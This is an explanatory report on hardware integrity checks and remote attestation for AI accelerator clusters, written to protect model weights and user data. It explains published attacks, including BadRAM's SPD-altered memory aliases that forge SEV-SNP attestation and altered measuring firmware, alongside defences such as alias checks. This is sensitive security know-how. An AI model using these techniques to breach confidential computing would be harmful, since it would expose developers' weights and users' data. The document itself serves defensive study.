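# Load-time hardware integrity checks and remote attestation in AI accelerator clusters

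## Hardware, adversaries and the checks made before a workload runs

Load-time checks are tests a computer runs on its own hardware and firmware between power-on and the start of a protected workload. Firmware is the software built into a board or device that sets it up before an operating system runs. A load-time check can test whether the memory matches its recorded size, whether the connections between chips lead where they should, or whether a device runs code that its maker approved. Remote attestation sends the results to a remote party in a signed report of the machine's state, so that the party can judge the machine before sending it anything valuable.

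Both techniques matter most where one party's programs run on another party's hardware. In an AI cluster, a large group of linked servers that train or run AI models, three things are at stake. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, called weights the crown jewels of a developer's work because a thief gets the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing in a form ready to use. The second is the data that users send to the model. The third is the accuracy of the operator's claims about what ran. An operator might say that a protected machine ran a certain model when a different machine or a different model was used.

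### One server, then a cluster

Most of the arithmetic in an AI server happens on graphics processors (GPUs), also called accelerators. The DGX B300 from NVIDIA, the leading maker of these chips, has eight GPUs and two ordinary processors (host CPUs) from Intel. The host CPUs start the machine, run its operating system and pass work to the GPUs. They have 2 TB of memory as standard and 4 TB at most, on plug-in modules called DIMMs, which the owner can add on site. Each GPU has 288 GB of separate memory inside its chip package.

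A technician can pull out a DIMM and put it back, but reaching the GPU's memory means opening the package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's GPU security by IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes this as difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

Two switch chips, which NVIDIA calls NVSwitches, carry traffic between the GPUs. The previous H100 generation used four, and NVIDIA wired every GPU to all of them so that any GPU could exchange data with any other at full speed. Eight network cards in the DGX B300 connect directly to the GPUs and link them to other servers, while two more handle storage and management traffic. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets administrators operate the server remotely. It boots on standby power before the host does, and it stays available even when too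 few power supplies work to start the rest of the machine.

Other companies also sell servers with the same GPUs. Supermicro, for example, sells one with the same eight-GPU assembly, plus 32 DIMM slots for up to 8 TB of host memory. Customers with identical GPUs may therefore depend on boards and board firmware from different makers.

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters, groups DGX B300 servers into units of 72 and joins eight units. The resulting cluster has 576 servers, 4,608 GPUs, 1,152 host CPUs and, for the compute network alone, 100 switches. Each server can hold up to 4 TB of memory, which takes 32 of the 128 GB modules that NVIDIA sells, so a cluster with the maximum memory would contain 18,432 removable memory modules.

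In newer designs, the basic machine is a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA introduced in 2026, has 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs, with all the GPUs joined by switches. Each CPU shares one range of memory addresses with its two GPUs, but the CPU's memory is still on compact, removable SOCAMM modules. For a 100-megawatt site with about 40,000 of these GPUs, NVIDIA puts GPU memory at 12 petabytes and CPU memory at up to 30 petabytes, so more than two thirds of the site's memory could be removable.

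### From power-on to workload

The start-up order below follows AMD's server processors. Intel's differs in detail, and less of it is public. For *FABRICKED*, an ETH Zurich study, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde set out to examine both makers' checks on the links inside the processor, but they dropped Intel because its mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

| Stage | What runs | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
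| Standby | Firmware of the management controller | The server's maker |
| Power-on | Permanent boot code in the processor, then signed firmware on the security processor | AMD |
| Memory start-up | More security-processor firmware, which switches on the memory and copies the board firmware into it | AMD |
| Board start-up | Board firmware (UEFI) on the main cores | AMD and the board's maker |
| Host start-up | Bootloader, operating system and hypervisor | Software suppliers whom the operator chooses |
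| Guest start-up | The customer's virtual machine, including the GPU driver | The customer and NVIDIA |
| GPU start-up | Firmware on the GPU's own small processors | NVIDIA |
| Workload | The model and the software that trains or serves it | The AI developer |

The security processor is a small, separate processor on the chip that runs vendor-signed code and enforces the chip's security rules. On AMD's chips it is also the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every later check assumes. According to the documentation of coreboot, an open-source firmware project, the security processor first runs boot code that nobody can alter after manufacture. It then finds the next piece of firmware in a flash chip on the board, verifies it and runs it. It releases the main cores only after the memory is working.

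This kind of verification uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short, fixed-length number calculated from a file of any length. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and if the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the vendor uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but the file may still contain mistakes.

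The board firmware runs next. It follows the UEFI standard, the successor to BIOS, and on AMD machines it combines AMD's start-up code with the board maker's own. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the rest of the boot process into six phases. The firmware controls the first four, and the bootloader and the operating system's kernel follow. Secure Boot, an optional UEFI feature, checks programs during these phases against a list of forbidden hashes and certificates and a list of allowed ones. It blocks any program that matches the forbidden list or doesn't match the allowed list. A machine set to boot fast may skip these checks for programs it uses often. Secure Boot acts only on the local machine and cannot by itself report its state to an outsider.

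On some older AMD chips, according to coreboot, the security processor can keep the main cores in reset until it has verified the equipment maker's signature on the board firmware. AMD's current protection for rented machines does not depend on such a check. Schlüter and colleagues put modified board firmware on a test machine, and the machine booted with the protection switched on. This did not violate AMD's guarantees, because AMD tells customers not to trust the board firmware. But it means the security processor must catch any dangerous setting that the board firmware makes.

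The operating system and the hypervisor load after the firmware. The hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. It assigns memory to each virtual machine by physical address, the number the processor uses to refer to a location in memory. Every memory access rule assumes that one physical address corresponds to one location. Last, the driver in the customer's virtual machine passes firmware to the GPU, where a security processor checks NVIDIA's signature before the firmware runs.

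### Trusted execution environments

In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines it manages. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware protects from the machine's operator, and a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine inside one. Wilke's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (University of Lübeck, 2025), compares the three main designs for servers. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects individual programs. AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (2021) protect whole virtual machines, so customers can move existing software into them with little change.

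All three encrypt data on its way from the processor to the memory modules. The first version of SGX could also detect altered data and ensure that nobody passed off old data as current, a property called freshness. These guarantees limited how much memory it could protect. Later designs gave up freshness to cover large memories, and only TDX kept a check for alterations, a 28-bit code stored in the same memory modules as the data. They rely instead on access rules. The processor stops the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's memory, and on Intel's designs it also stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted contents. These rules work on physical addresses, so they depend on the machine having an accurate map of its memory. This is a large part of why checks on memory and routing matter before the workload starts.

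GPUs need a different arrangement because they compute on unencrypted data in their own memory. NVIDIA's version, introduced with the H100 generation, requires a CVM on the host. It blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and encrypts data traveling between the CVM and the GPU.

### Four adversaries

The *software adversary* controls the host's operating system and hypervisor. A cloud company's administrators have this power as part of their jobs, and an intruder who takes over their accounts gains it. On a machine without a TEE, this adversary can read the weights and the users' prompts, since the host normally has free access to the GPU's memory as well as its own. A TEE should prevent this, but the adversary still decides when a CVM runs and which GPU it receives, and in the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, it can also load different firmware onto the GPU. It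 can also move a job to an unprotected machine and lie about it, which attestation is designed to detect. Load-time checks do not address some other leaks. For example, Wilke interrupted CVMs after nearly every instruction and inferred secrets from the pattern of their activity.

The *firmware adversary* has all of this and also controls the board firmware. It needs only the ability to install a changed firmware image, not physical access, so it could be the operator, a dishonest supplier or an intruder with enough privileges. Schlüter and colleagues showed that an adversary with this control can change how the processor routes memory traffic, and so read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation report. Weights pass through the CVM on their way to the GPU, so this adversary could copy them there without their owner seeing anything wrong in the report.

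The *visiting adversary* can touch the machine for a few minutes and must then leave with any tools. Technicians, couriers and warehouse staff have this kind of access, as do employees of shared data centres, where some customers will keep their own clusters, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The visitor leaves behind an altered original part, such as a memory module that now misreports its size. Wilke and co-workers used that change, together with control of the host's software, to forge reports on SEV-SNP. SGX and TDX resisted the attack because they check at boot for the address aliasing it causes. The visitor could gain much the same things as the firmware adversary, but the alteration has to survive the next start-up, when a load-time check may detect it.

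An *implant adversary* can leave extra hardware in place, such as an interposer, a circuit between the processor and its memory that can watch or alter their signals. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays an account of one such attack, TEE.fail, which takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. It works on DDR5, the memory type in current servers, whereas two similar attacks a month earlier worked only on the older DDR4. According to that account, the protections from CPU makers and NVIDIA cannot be relied on after the attack. This is the most damaging case for a cluster because it exposes weights and prompts and also undermines the reports a customer would use to tell a sound machine from a compromised one. An implant can also behave normally while the machine boots and change its behaviour later.

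The sources disagree about how much physical attack a trusted execution environment should withstand. Schneier rejects the excuse that such attacks need physical access, since these products are supposed to guard against it. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes adversaries with physical access to the host but excludes those who open the chip package. It also excludes denial of service, because whoever runs a machine can always switch it off.

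### Genuine, correctly configured, and still so later

A check can establish one property of a component, such as whether it is genuine, without establishing others. To make a chip's origin verifiable, its maker can place a secret key in it during manufacture, as NVIDIA does with its GPUs. A signature made with that key then shows where the chip came from. A plain memory module has no comparable key, which is one reason memory is checked by testing it.

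Genuine hardware can have dangerous settings. The NSA describes a case known as PKFail, in which manufacturers shipped genuine machines with test certificates still installed in Secure Boot. Some of the matching keys had become public, so attackers could bypass Secure Boot. The processor in the *FABRICKED* experiments was also a genuine AMD part with AMD's own signed firmware. Checking the configuration requires either comparing it with known good values or directly testing how the hardware behaves.

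A start-up check establishes the machine's state only at start-up. Machines infected with BlackLotus, malware that attacked the Windows bootloader, still showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing after the later boot stages had lost access to its lists. Keeping the machine in a correct state requires lasting protection, such as settings that lock until the next restart, repeated checks, or encryption that detects every alteration as it happens. The software, firmware and visiting adversaries mostly exploit gaps in configuration, but the implant adversary can wait to act until the checks are over.

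### Tampering and ordinary faults

Memory can also fail without an attack, because cells wear out, contacts work loose, and stray radiation flips bits. Servers therefore use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data to repair small errors. Vera Rubin GPUs test themselves when idle and can repair some of their on-chip memory. NVIDIA presents these functions as reliability features, separate from attestation.

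Some tests detect both faults and tampering. Two physical addresses can reach the same memory cell because an address line is broken or because someone has altered the module to misreport its size. A test that writes to one address and looks for the value at another will catch either problem, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Unlike a fault, an adversary who knows the test can try to pass it. Error-correcting codes are also weak against adversaries because they involve no secret, so anyone able to change the data can also write matching extra bits. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

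In a cluster with 18,000 modules, some will fail in normal use, and a tampered module may at first look like another faulty one. In either case, the safe response at boot is to keep the protected workload off the machine. Operators can then replace a faulty module, but if a module was tampered with, they need to find out who had access to the server and which other machines those people reached.

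## How boot measurements become a signed report

A machine can use secure boot, measured boot, or both before it runs a piece of firmware or software. Secure boot checks the program against lists of allowed and forbidden code and blocks it if it fails. Measured boot stores a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the program's code or configuration, and then lets the program run regardless of the hash.

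Secure boot works without outside help. If malware replaces the bootloader on an unmonitored server, the signature check fails and the malware never runs. Measured boot alone would record the malware's hash and start it, and the malware could copy data out before anyone read the record. Some firmware infections, such as MosaicRegressor and LoJax, can also survive a new operating system or even a new hard drive on misconfigured machines, according to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026).

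Measured boot helps when vulnerable or malicious code has a valid signature. An old bootloader with a known flaw still has a valid signature from its maker, and Secure Boot accepts it until someone adds it to that machine's forbidden list. In the PKFail case, leaked test keys let attackers bypass the check. In both situations, the measurement still differs from the expected one, so a remote party who knows the expected value can refuse to trust the machine. This works only if the measurements are stored where the measured code cannot rewrite them.

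### The hash-extension rule

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component that keeps measurements in special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* them. As Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the operation, the TPM joins the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new = H(old || measurement)

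Here H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. The registers used for the boot record return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose every value has three digits. A toy hash function joins the old value and the measurement into a six-digit number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. The approved measurements are 412 for the firmware, 275 for the bootloader and 638 for the kernel. An attacker then changes the bootloader, and its measurement becomes 891.

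| Register value | Approved boot | Changed bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 000 | 000 |
| After the firmware | 412 | 412 |
| After the bootloader | 514 | 133 |
| After the kernel | 186 | 040 |

The same kernel ran in both cases, but the final values differ because each depends on everything measured before it. The order of measurement also affects the value, so measuring the approved kernel before the approved bootloader would give 912.

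The toy function has a weakness that a real hash function must not have. After the changed bootloader is measured, an attacker could return the register to 186 by extending it with 784 instead of the kernel's 638. With SHA-256, a common real hash function, finding such a value would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. This is why software cannot remove a measurement once the TPM has taken it in, as Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers*.

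A final value of 040 shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log can be kept in ordinary storage because anyone can check it by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the register. The TPM signs the register's value with a private key to make it useful to someone far away. Arthur and Challener call the signed result an attestation, or quote.

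The rule protects measurements only after they reach the TPM. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a TPM does not inspect the firmware itself. Some other component has to supply the values. In measured boot, each stage measures the next one before starting it. A malicious bootloader could supply a false measurement of the kernel, but the firmware would already have recorded the bootloader. The code that takes the first measurement has no earlier stage to measure it. This code is called the core root of trust for measurement, and everything after it depends on its being trustworthy.

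### Keys that change with the firmware

Small devices such as network cards often have no TPM. For these devices, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, developed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which uses the firmware's measurement to derive a secret that only that firmware receives. The group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes the process.

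The manufacturer puts a random secret, different for every device, into the chip. After each reset, only the DICE hardware or code can read this secret. It hashes the first layer of firmware, combines the hash with the secret, and blocks all further access to the secret. Then it erases any traces from memory and starts the firmware, handing over the combined value:

derived value = H(device secret || H(first firmware layer))

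The maker can replace the outer hash with HMAC, a keyed hash, which protects the device secret better. With either method, nobody can feasibly recover the secret from the derived value.

The firmware uses the derived value to generate a private signing key and matching public key. The same firmware on the same device generates the same keys after every restart. If an attacker changes one byte of the firmware, the inner hash and the derived value change, so the altered firmware generates different keys. It cannot calculate the old private key without the device secret, which is already inaccessible when the firmware starts.

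DICE can extend through later boot layers. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe a chain in which each layer measures the next, issues a certificate for it and then clears its own private keys. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or piece of code. Altered firmware in a later layer can therefore still sign reports, but only with a new key, whose certificate comes from a layer that measured the altered code.

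A legitimate security patch also changes the key. If the patch affects the first layer, the device's identity changes, and the manufacturer has to decide how customers will recognize the device. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges two other weak points in DICE. Some manufacturers can update the DICE code, and the derived value does not reflect those updates, so customers have to trust the update process. And if approved firmware leaks its derived value, whoever obtains it can impersonate the device.

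### A challenge and its response

A signature is useful only to someone who knows whose key made it and what the signed values should be. In RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main technical standards body, Birkholz and colleagues divide the work of producing and checking a report into roles. The *attester* is the machine that produces the report. The *verifier* judges the report, and the *relying party* uses that judgement to make a decision. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly. The manufacturer often also supplies the reference values, which are the measurements that genuine, approved components should produce.

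One of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues list is protecting a machine-learning model, by releasing the model or its decryption key only to a device that passes. Suppose an AI developer has put encrypted weights on a rented server. The developer is the relying party, the server is the attester and the maker of its processor is the endorser. The exchange could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
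2. The server's security hardware puts the nonce and the boot measurements into a report and signs it.
3. The server returns the report, along with certificates for the signing key.
4. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and the certificates, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs its conclusion and sends it to the developer, whose own software decides whether to release the key to the weights.

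The developer could also run the verifier, and would then have one fewer party to trust. If the server's operator runs it instead, the developer can rely on a favourable result only as far as they trust the operator, unless the verifier first proves its own state in the same way.

**The nonce** prevents replay. Without it, an operator could save a report made while the server was sound, change the firmware, and then send the old report again. Timestamps could also prevent replay, but many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own and would have to rely on one the operator controls.

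A nonce establishes only when the server signed the report. If a server started 30 days ago and signs its boot measurements two seconds after receiving the nonce, the new signature covers measurements that are 30 days old. The verifier can limit how old the measurements can be, but it has to trust the server to report their age correctly. The server's state could also change immediately after it signs.

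**The certificate chain** links the key that signed the report to the device's manufacturer. Without it, anyone could generate a key and sign a fake report containing the measurements the verifier expects. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for another key, which may sign one for the next, until the chain reaches the key that signed the report. The verifier needs to know only the root key in advance. A valid chain shows that the signing key belongs to one of the manufacturer's devices, but that could be any device the company has ever made. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a business that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. An AI developer who cares which server receives the model weights must likewise check the individual device's identity.

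Comparing measurements with **reference values** detects a genuine machine that runs the wrong code. A verifier might accept any of several approved versions, or any value within a range. It also has to obtain the reference values securely, since an attacker who can edit the list can approve altered firmware. NVIDIA runs a public service that supplies signed reference values for its GPUs, network cards and switches. An IETF wiki page explains one entry, for a version of the firmware on the ConnectX-7 network card. The entry contains four hashes and a number. The number's meaning is undocumented for this card, and the explanation on the page is inferred from a related product, but a verifier can still check that the number matches.

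**The revocation check** looks for keys and certificates that can no longer be trusted, even though the manufacturer issued them. If someone extracts a device's private key, every report signed with it will still have a valid signature and certificate chain. The manufacturer can only add the certificate to a revocation list and rely on verifiers to check it. The certificate for the key that signs the reference values in the ConnectX-7 entry is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so someone who stole that key could approve false values for years if verifiers skipped the revocation check.

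*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange with an NVIDIA GPU that includes all four checks, although the GPU has its own certificate chain.

### How a host questions its devices

The host needs a common way to query the many devices in a server that run their own firmware, and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides one. DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers, maintains SPDM, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) makes it an international standard.

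In DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a requester queries a responder. The host would usually be the requester and a GPU or network card the responder. They first agree on a protocol version, the functions they both support and the cryptographic methods they will use. The host then asks for hashes of the device's certificates. If the hashes match certificates it has stored, it can use those copies. Otherwise it requests the full chain.

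Next the host sends a challenge containing a random number. The device signs its answer together with that number and a transcript of the messages so far. If an attacker between the host and the device altered the early messages to make them settle on a weaker method, the two sides' transcripts would differ and the signature check would fail.

The host can now request measurements. Under DMTF's definition, a measurement can describe hardware, firmware, software or configuration, and it can be a hash or the raw data. The two sides can then agree on keys for an encrypted connection. The host can also prove its identity to the device, which matters if the device would otherwise give secrets to any machine that requested them.

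SPDM works well with DICE. A device can have a permanent key that identifies the hardware and a second key that depends on its current firmware. The permanent key signs a certificate for the second key, so after an update the host can see that the firmware has changed but the hardware is the same.

The standard makes signing the measurements optional, and an unsigned list gives the host no proof of which device produced it. DMTF leaves security policy to others, so a host that follows the protocol correctly could still collect a bad measurement and do nothing about it. The standard does advise against trusting a device in a debug mode that allows access to its keys or changes to its firmware.

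The available products also vary. According to de Freitas and colleagues, chip and server makers are still developing hardware with SPDM. The network devices covered by NVIDIA (2025) use version 1.1, while DMTF has reached version 1.4. These devices answer requests for certificates, challenges and measurements, but NVIDIA's list of supported commands has none for exchanging keys, so a host can use SPDM to check the devices but not to open an encrypted connection to them. The format of reference values is also unsettled. In early 2026, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still included the format that NVIDIA uses for the ConnectX-7, and NVIDIA's other products use a different one.

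The checks take little time. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, measured tens of milliseconds to set up SPDM with a simple virtual device. If real devices took about as long, checking the 20 components in a DGX B300 (GPUs, switch chips and network cards) one after another would add less than two seconds to its start-up. Encrypting all later traffic can add far more delay. It slowed long sequential reads and writes by several orders of magnitude on the virtual hard drive that Alves and colleagues built.

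de Freitas and colleagues moved the checks into the board firmware, so that they happen before an operating system loads. Their emulated machine stops if someone has altered its firmware. If a plug-in device fails its check, the machine continues to boot but does not let the firmware use that device. These checks added 13% to the number of instructions during the firmware stage and 8% to the number of processor cycles. The result comes from an emulator, so it shows that the design works and gives only a rough idea of its cost on a real server.

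### Altered measuring code

All of this assumes that the code taking the first measurement is intact. *BIOS Chronomancy*, a 2013 paper by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, showed what happens when it isn't. They tested a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop, whose measuring code was part of the BIOS, the older kind of board firmware, so it was stored in the same rewritable memory as the code it was supposed to check.

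The researchers made a 51-byte change to the measuring code. On the next start-up, the code sent the TPM a stored copy of the correct measurement instead of hashing the altered BIOS. In the toy example, the altered firmware would supply 412 as its own measurement, the bootloader and kernel would supply their usual values, and the register would end at 186 as before. The TPM followed the extension rule correctly, and a signature on that register would be valid. A nonce would not have helped, because the report was new even though the measurement inside it was old.

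The experiment used one laptop, but all the measuring code that Butterworth and colleagues had seen by then had the same weakness, because it started in firmware that someone could change. A second piece of test malware survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy.

Their fix was to time the measuring code as it checks itself, with help from the TPM. The check is a calculation designed so that an altered copy needs extra steps to produce the right answer, so a correct answer that arrives too late is a sign of tampering. The group built this into a manufacturer's BIOS, where it detected both pieces of malware.

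Another solution is to start the chain somewhere the attacker cannot modify. AMD's security processor starts from permanent code inside the chip, and a DICE device can do the same. In the emulated design of de Freitas and colleagues, the TPM hashes the board firmware before any of it runs, so the firmware does not have to measure itself.

### Protecting the firmware on the board

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-193, addresses the same problem for whole machines. It groups the defences under protection, detection and recovery. Protection means preventing unauthorized changes, for example by accepting only signed updates. Detection means noticing a change that got through, and recovery means restoring a good version quickly and securely.

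The guidelines cover much more than BIOS or UEFI firmware. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* applies them to the baseboard management controller. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that a hard disk's controller, which has its own firmware, may need a root of trust separate from the host's. An AI server has many such devices from several makers, and their firmware can be compromised even if the host processor is sound.

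Server makers can put a root of trust on the board as a separate programmable chip. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add one because protection built into the main processor covers only part of the machine. The chip typically checks the stored firmware before letting the other processors start, and replaces a damaged copy with a good one. Because the chip does not run the firmware it checks, the change that Butterworth and colleagues made would not have given them control of the check. It would also be harder for malware to resist overwriting, because the infected firmware would not control its own replacement.

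These defences work inside the machine, much like Secure Boot. A remote customer learns their results only if the board's chip also signs a report or passes the results to something else that signs one.

### Properties that nobody measured

A report can contain only what some component measured and passed on. A hash of a firmware image identifies the version but does not show whether that version has flaws. A customer who cannot read a vendor's closed code has to trust the vendor on this. Settings need to be measured separately, since Schlüter and colleagues rerouted memory traffic even though the firmware was genuine and signed.

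Added hardware can escape measurement. An interposer between the processor and its memory need not have firmware that the host can hash, and it need not respond to SPDM requests. The host therefore has no way of knowing that the interposer is there.

An ordinary memory module carries a small chip that stores the module's size and layout, and the board firmware normally uses those values to set up the memory. If someone changes the recorded size, the firmware hashes stay the same because the firmware has not changed. A verifier would still see a valid chain, a new nonce and a full set of matching measurements. The report can reveal the problem only if trusted code tests the actual memory during start-up and includes the result.

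## Memory modules that misreport their size, and how alias checks find them

A small chip on the memory module, called the serial presence detect (SPD) chip, stores the module's size, layout, speed, serial number and manufacturing date. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, defines the format. At start-up, the board firmware uses these values to set up the memory controller, the part of the processor that turns each physical address into a request to a particular module.

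The firmware needs this record because a technician may have changed the modules since the last start, but nothing in the record proves that it is correct. It has no signature, only a checksum that catches accidental errors and that anyone can recalculate. JEDEC requires manufacturers to lock the section that holds the size, but Wilke points out that the standard also requires that anyone with physical access to the module be able to undo the lock, because the lock is meant to prevent accidental overwriting.

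Accidental errors also tend to be noticed, because if the recorded size is too large, programs overwrite each other's data and the machine is likely to crash. An adversary who controls the operating system can prevent this by keeping ordinary software from using the nonexistent memory.

### Two addresses for one cell

A memory chip arranges its cells in grids called banks, each with rows and columns. A module has one or more ranks, which are groups of chips that work together. To reach a location, the memory controller sends the module a rank, a bank, a row and a column.

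Take a 64 GiB DDR5 module with two ranks (a GiB is 2^30 bytes). Choosing the rank takes 1 bit, the bank 5 bits, the row 17 bits and the column 10 bits:

1 + 5 + 17 + 10 = 33 bits

A module with 33 address bits, 17 of them for the row, has 2^33 locations of 8 bytes each, or 64 GiB. If someone changes its SPD record to list 18 row bits, the memory controller calculates 2^34 locations, or 128 GiB, and sends row numbers that are one bit longer. The module has no circuit for the extra bit and ignores it, so two requests that differ only in that bit reach the same location. The two physical addresses form a memory alias.

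If this is the machine's only module and the extra bit is the highest bit of the physical address, every address shares a memory cell with the address 64 GiB away. For example, addresses 10 GiB and 74 GiB reach the same cell. Real memory controllers combine address bits in more complicated ways, so these pairs can be harder to find.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps its access rules in a reverse map table, with one entry for each 4 KiB page of physical memory that a confidential virtual machine (CVM) could use. If the table covered all the memory in this example, it would have 33,554,432 entries for only 16,777,216 real pages. Suppose the entry for the page at 10 GiB assigns it to a CVM, so the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing there. The entry for the page at 74 GiB assigns that page to the hypervisor, so the processor allows a write there, and the write changes the CVM's data. The processor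 applies both rules correctly, but the protection fails because it depends on each physical address having its own location in memory.

The hypervisor can't read the encrypted data, but it can still copy the encrypted bytes and put them back later. SEV-SNP's encryption does not check whether data is current, so the old bytes decrypt normally when the CVM reads them.

### The BadRAM experiments

In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) showed that this works on real machines with about $10 of equipment. They disclosed the attack publicly in December 2024 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025. Wilke's thesis includes the full paper. The attacker needs only to handle one module once and then control the host's software, both of which the visiting adversary can do.

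The group tested four machines. In the table, "read" means obtaining a protected program's encrypted data, "write" means changing that data without detection, and "replay" means restoring an old version without detection.

| Protection | Processor and memory | Read | Write | Replay | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | EPYC 7313P, DDR4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Intel SGX, original version | Core i3-7100U, DDR4 | Yes | No | No | Cryptographic integrity and freshness |
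| Intel SGX, server version | Xeon 6330, DDR4 | No | No | No | Alias check and owner bit |
| Intel TDX | Xeon 5515+, DDR5 | No | No | No | Alias check and owner bit |

On the AMD machine, the researchers needed to alter only one module. They scrambled the contents of a buffer inside a running CVM. They also swapped two of a CVM's pages without the processor detecting it. This worked because AMD stored the reverse map table unencrypted in ordinary memory, so an alias to it let the hypervisor edit the table's access rules directly. The alias made possible again a class of attacks that AMD had designed SEV-SNP to stop.

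The same access let them forge attestation. When a CVM starts, AMD's security processor measures its initial contents and stores the result, the launch digest, in a record about that virtual machine. The record is kept in ordinary memory and encrypted with the security processor's own key, which stays the same until the physical machine restarts. The researchers launched the approved virtual machine and saved the encrypted digest. Then they launched an altered virtual machine, made sure its record was at the same physical address, and replaced its encrypted digest with the saved one. The security processor decrypted the saved digest and accepted it as the measurement of the altered virtual machine.

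A report made after the replay has a genuine signature and an approved measurement, and a nonce would not reveal that the digest inside it is stale. AMD also lets customers supply the expected digest in advance, so that the security processor starts nothing with a different digest, but the replay defeated this check too.

The group demonstrated the attack on a common setup, in which a CVM starts with a small program that sends its attestation report to the customer and receives the key to an encrypted disk in return. The altered version of this program passed the key to the hypervisor. An AI developer who releases the key to encrypted model weights after a similar check would expose the weights in the same way.

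The original SGX did much better because its cryptography detects changed or old data, so aliases only let an observer see when encrypted data changed. In one test, a protected program wrote to a random position in a 4,096-byte buffer, and the researchers could tell which of the buffer's 64 blocks it had written to. This can reveal secrets if a program uses them to choose where to write. An earlier attack that observed SGX memory traffic could see reads as well as writes, but it needed a $170,000 interposer.

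The full attack on SEV-SNP used DDR4 memory. The group also altered DDR5 modules, and AMD lists its fourth-generation server processors, which use DDR5, as affected.

### Unlocked SPD chips and dishonest firmware

Some attackers may not need to touch the module. Wilke and co-workers examined 24 modules, 18 of them DDR4 and six DDR5. The relevant sections of the SPD record were locked on all the DDR5 modules and most of the DDR4 modules, but not on two DDR4 modules from Corsair. Software with administrator rights might be able to rewrite the record on such a module. The researchers did not demonstrate this on a server, because both modules were a desktop type that did not fit their server boards.

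Some chipsets can also block software from writing to the SPD chip. But according to *Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM group's website, some manufacturers leave the SPD chip writable so that users can control decorative lights on gaming memory, and unlocked chips have already led to accidental corruption.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, the security bulletin on BadRAM, recommends using memory modules with locked SPD chips and maintaining good physical security. Locking the chip blocks attacks from software but does little against someone with physical access who can unlock it. A permanent lock, which the older DDR3 standard allowed, would help more, but the BadRAM group could still get around it by removing or replacing the chip.

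An adversary who controls the board firmware could also ignore a correct SPD record and configure the memory controller with false values. Firmware on some laptops and phones already supplies these values because their memory is soldered in place and has no SPD chip. Locking the SPD chip therefore does not guarantee that the memory controller has the right settings.

The firmware has to test the memory itself, because comparing the total memory with the purchase record is not enough either. That comparison would catch a 64 GiB module that reports 128 GiB, but not a 32 GiB module installed in its place that reports the expected 64 GiB.

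### How an alias check works

A full alias check can work like this:

1. Write a different tag to every block of memory. The tag could be the block's own address combined with a random number.
2. Make the processor send all cached data to the memory modules and discard its own copies.
3. Read every block back, using the same addresses.
4. Compare each value with the tag for that address, and refuse to start protected workloads if any of them differ.

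In the 64 GiB example, the check writes one tag to 10 GiB and later writes another to 74 GiB. Both go to the same cell, so the second replaces the first. When the check reads 10 GiB again, it gets the second tag instead of the first. The order matters, because a check that wrote and read each address before moving to the next would always read the correct tag.

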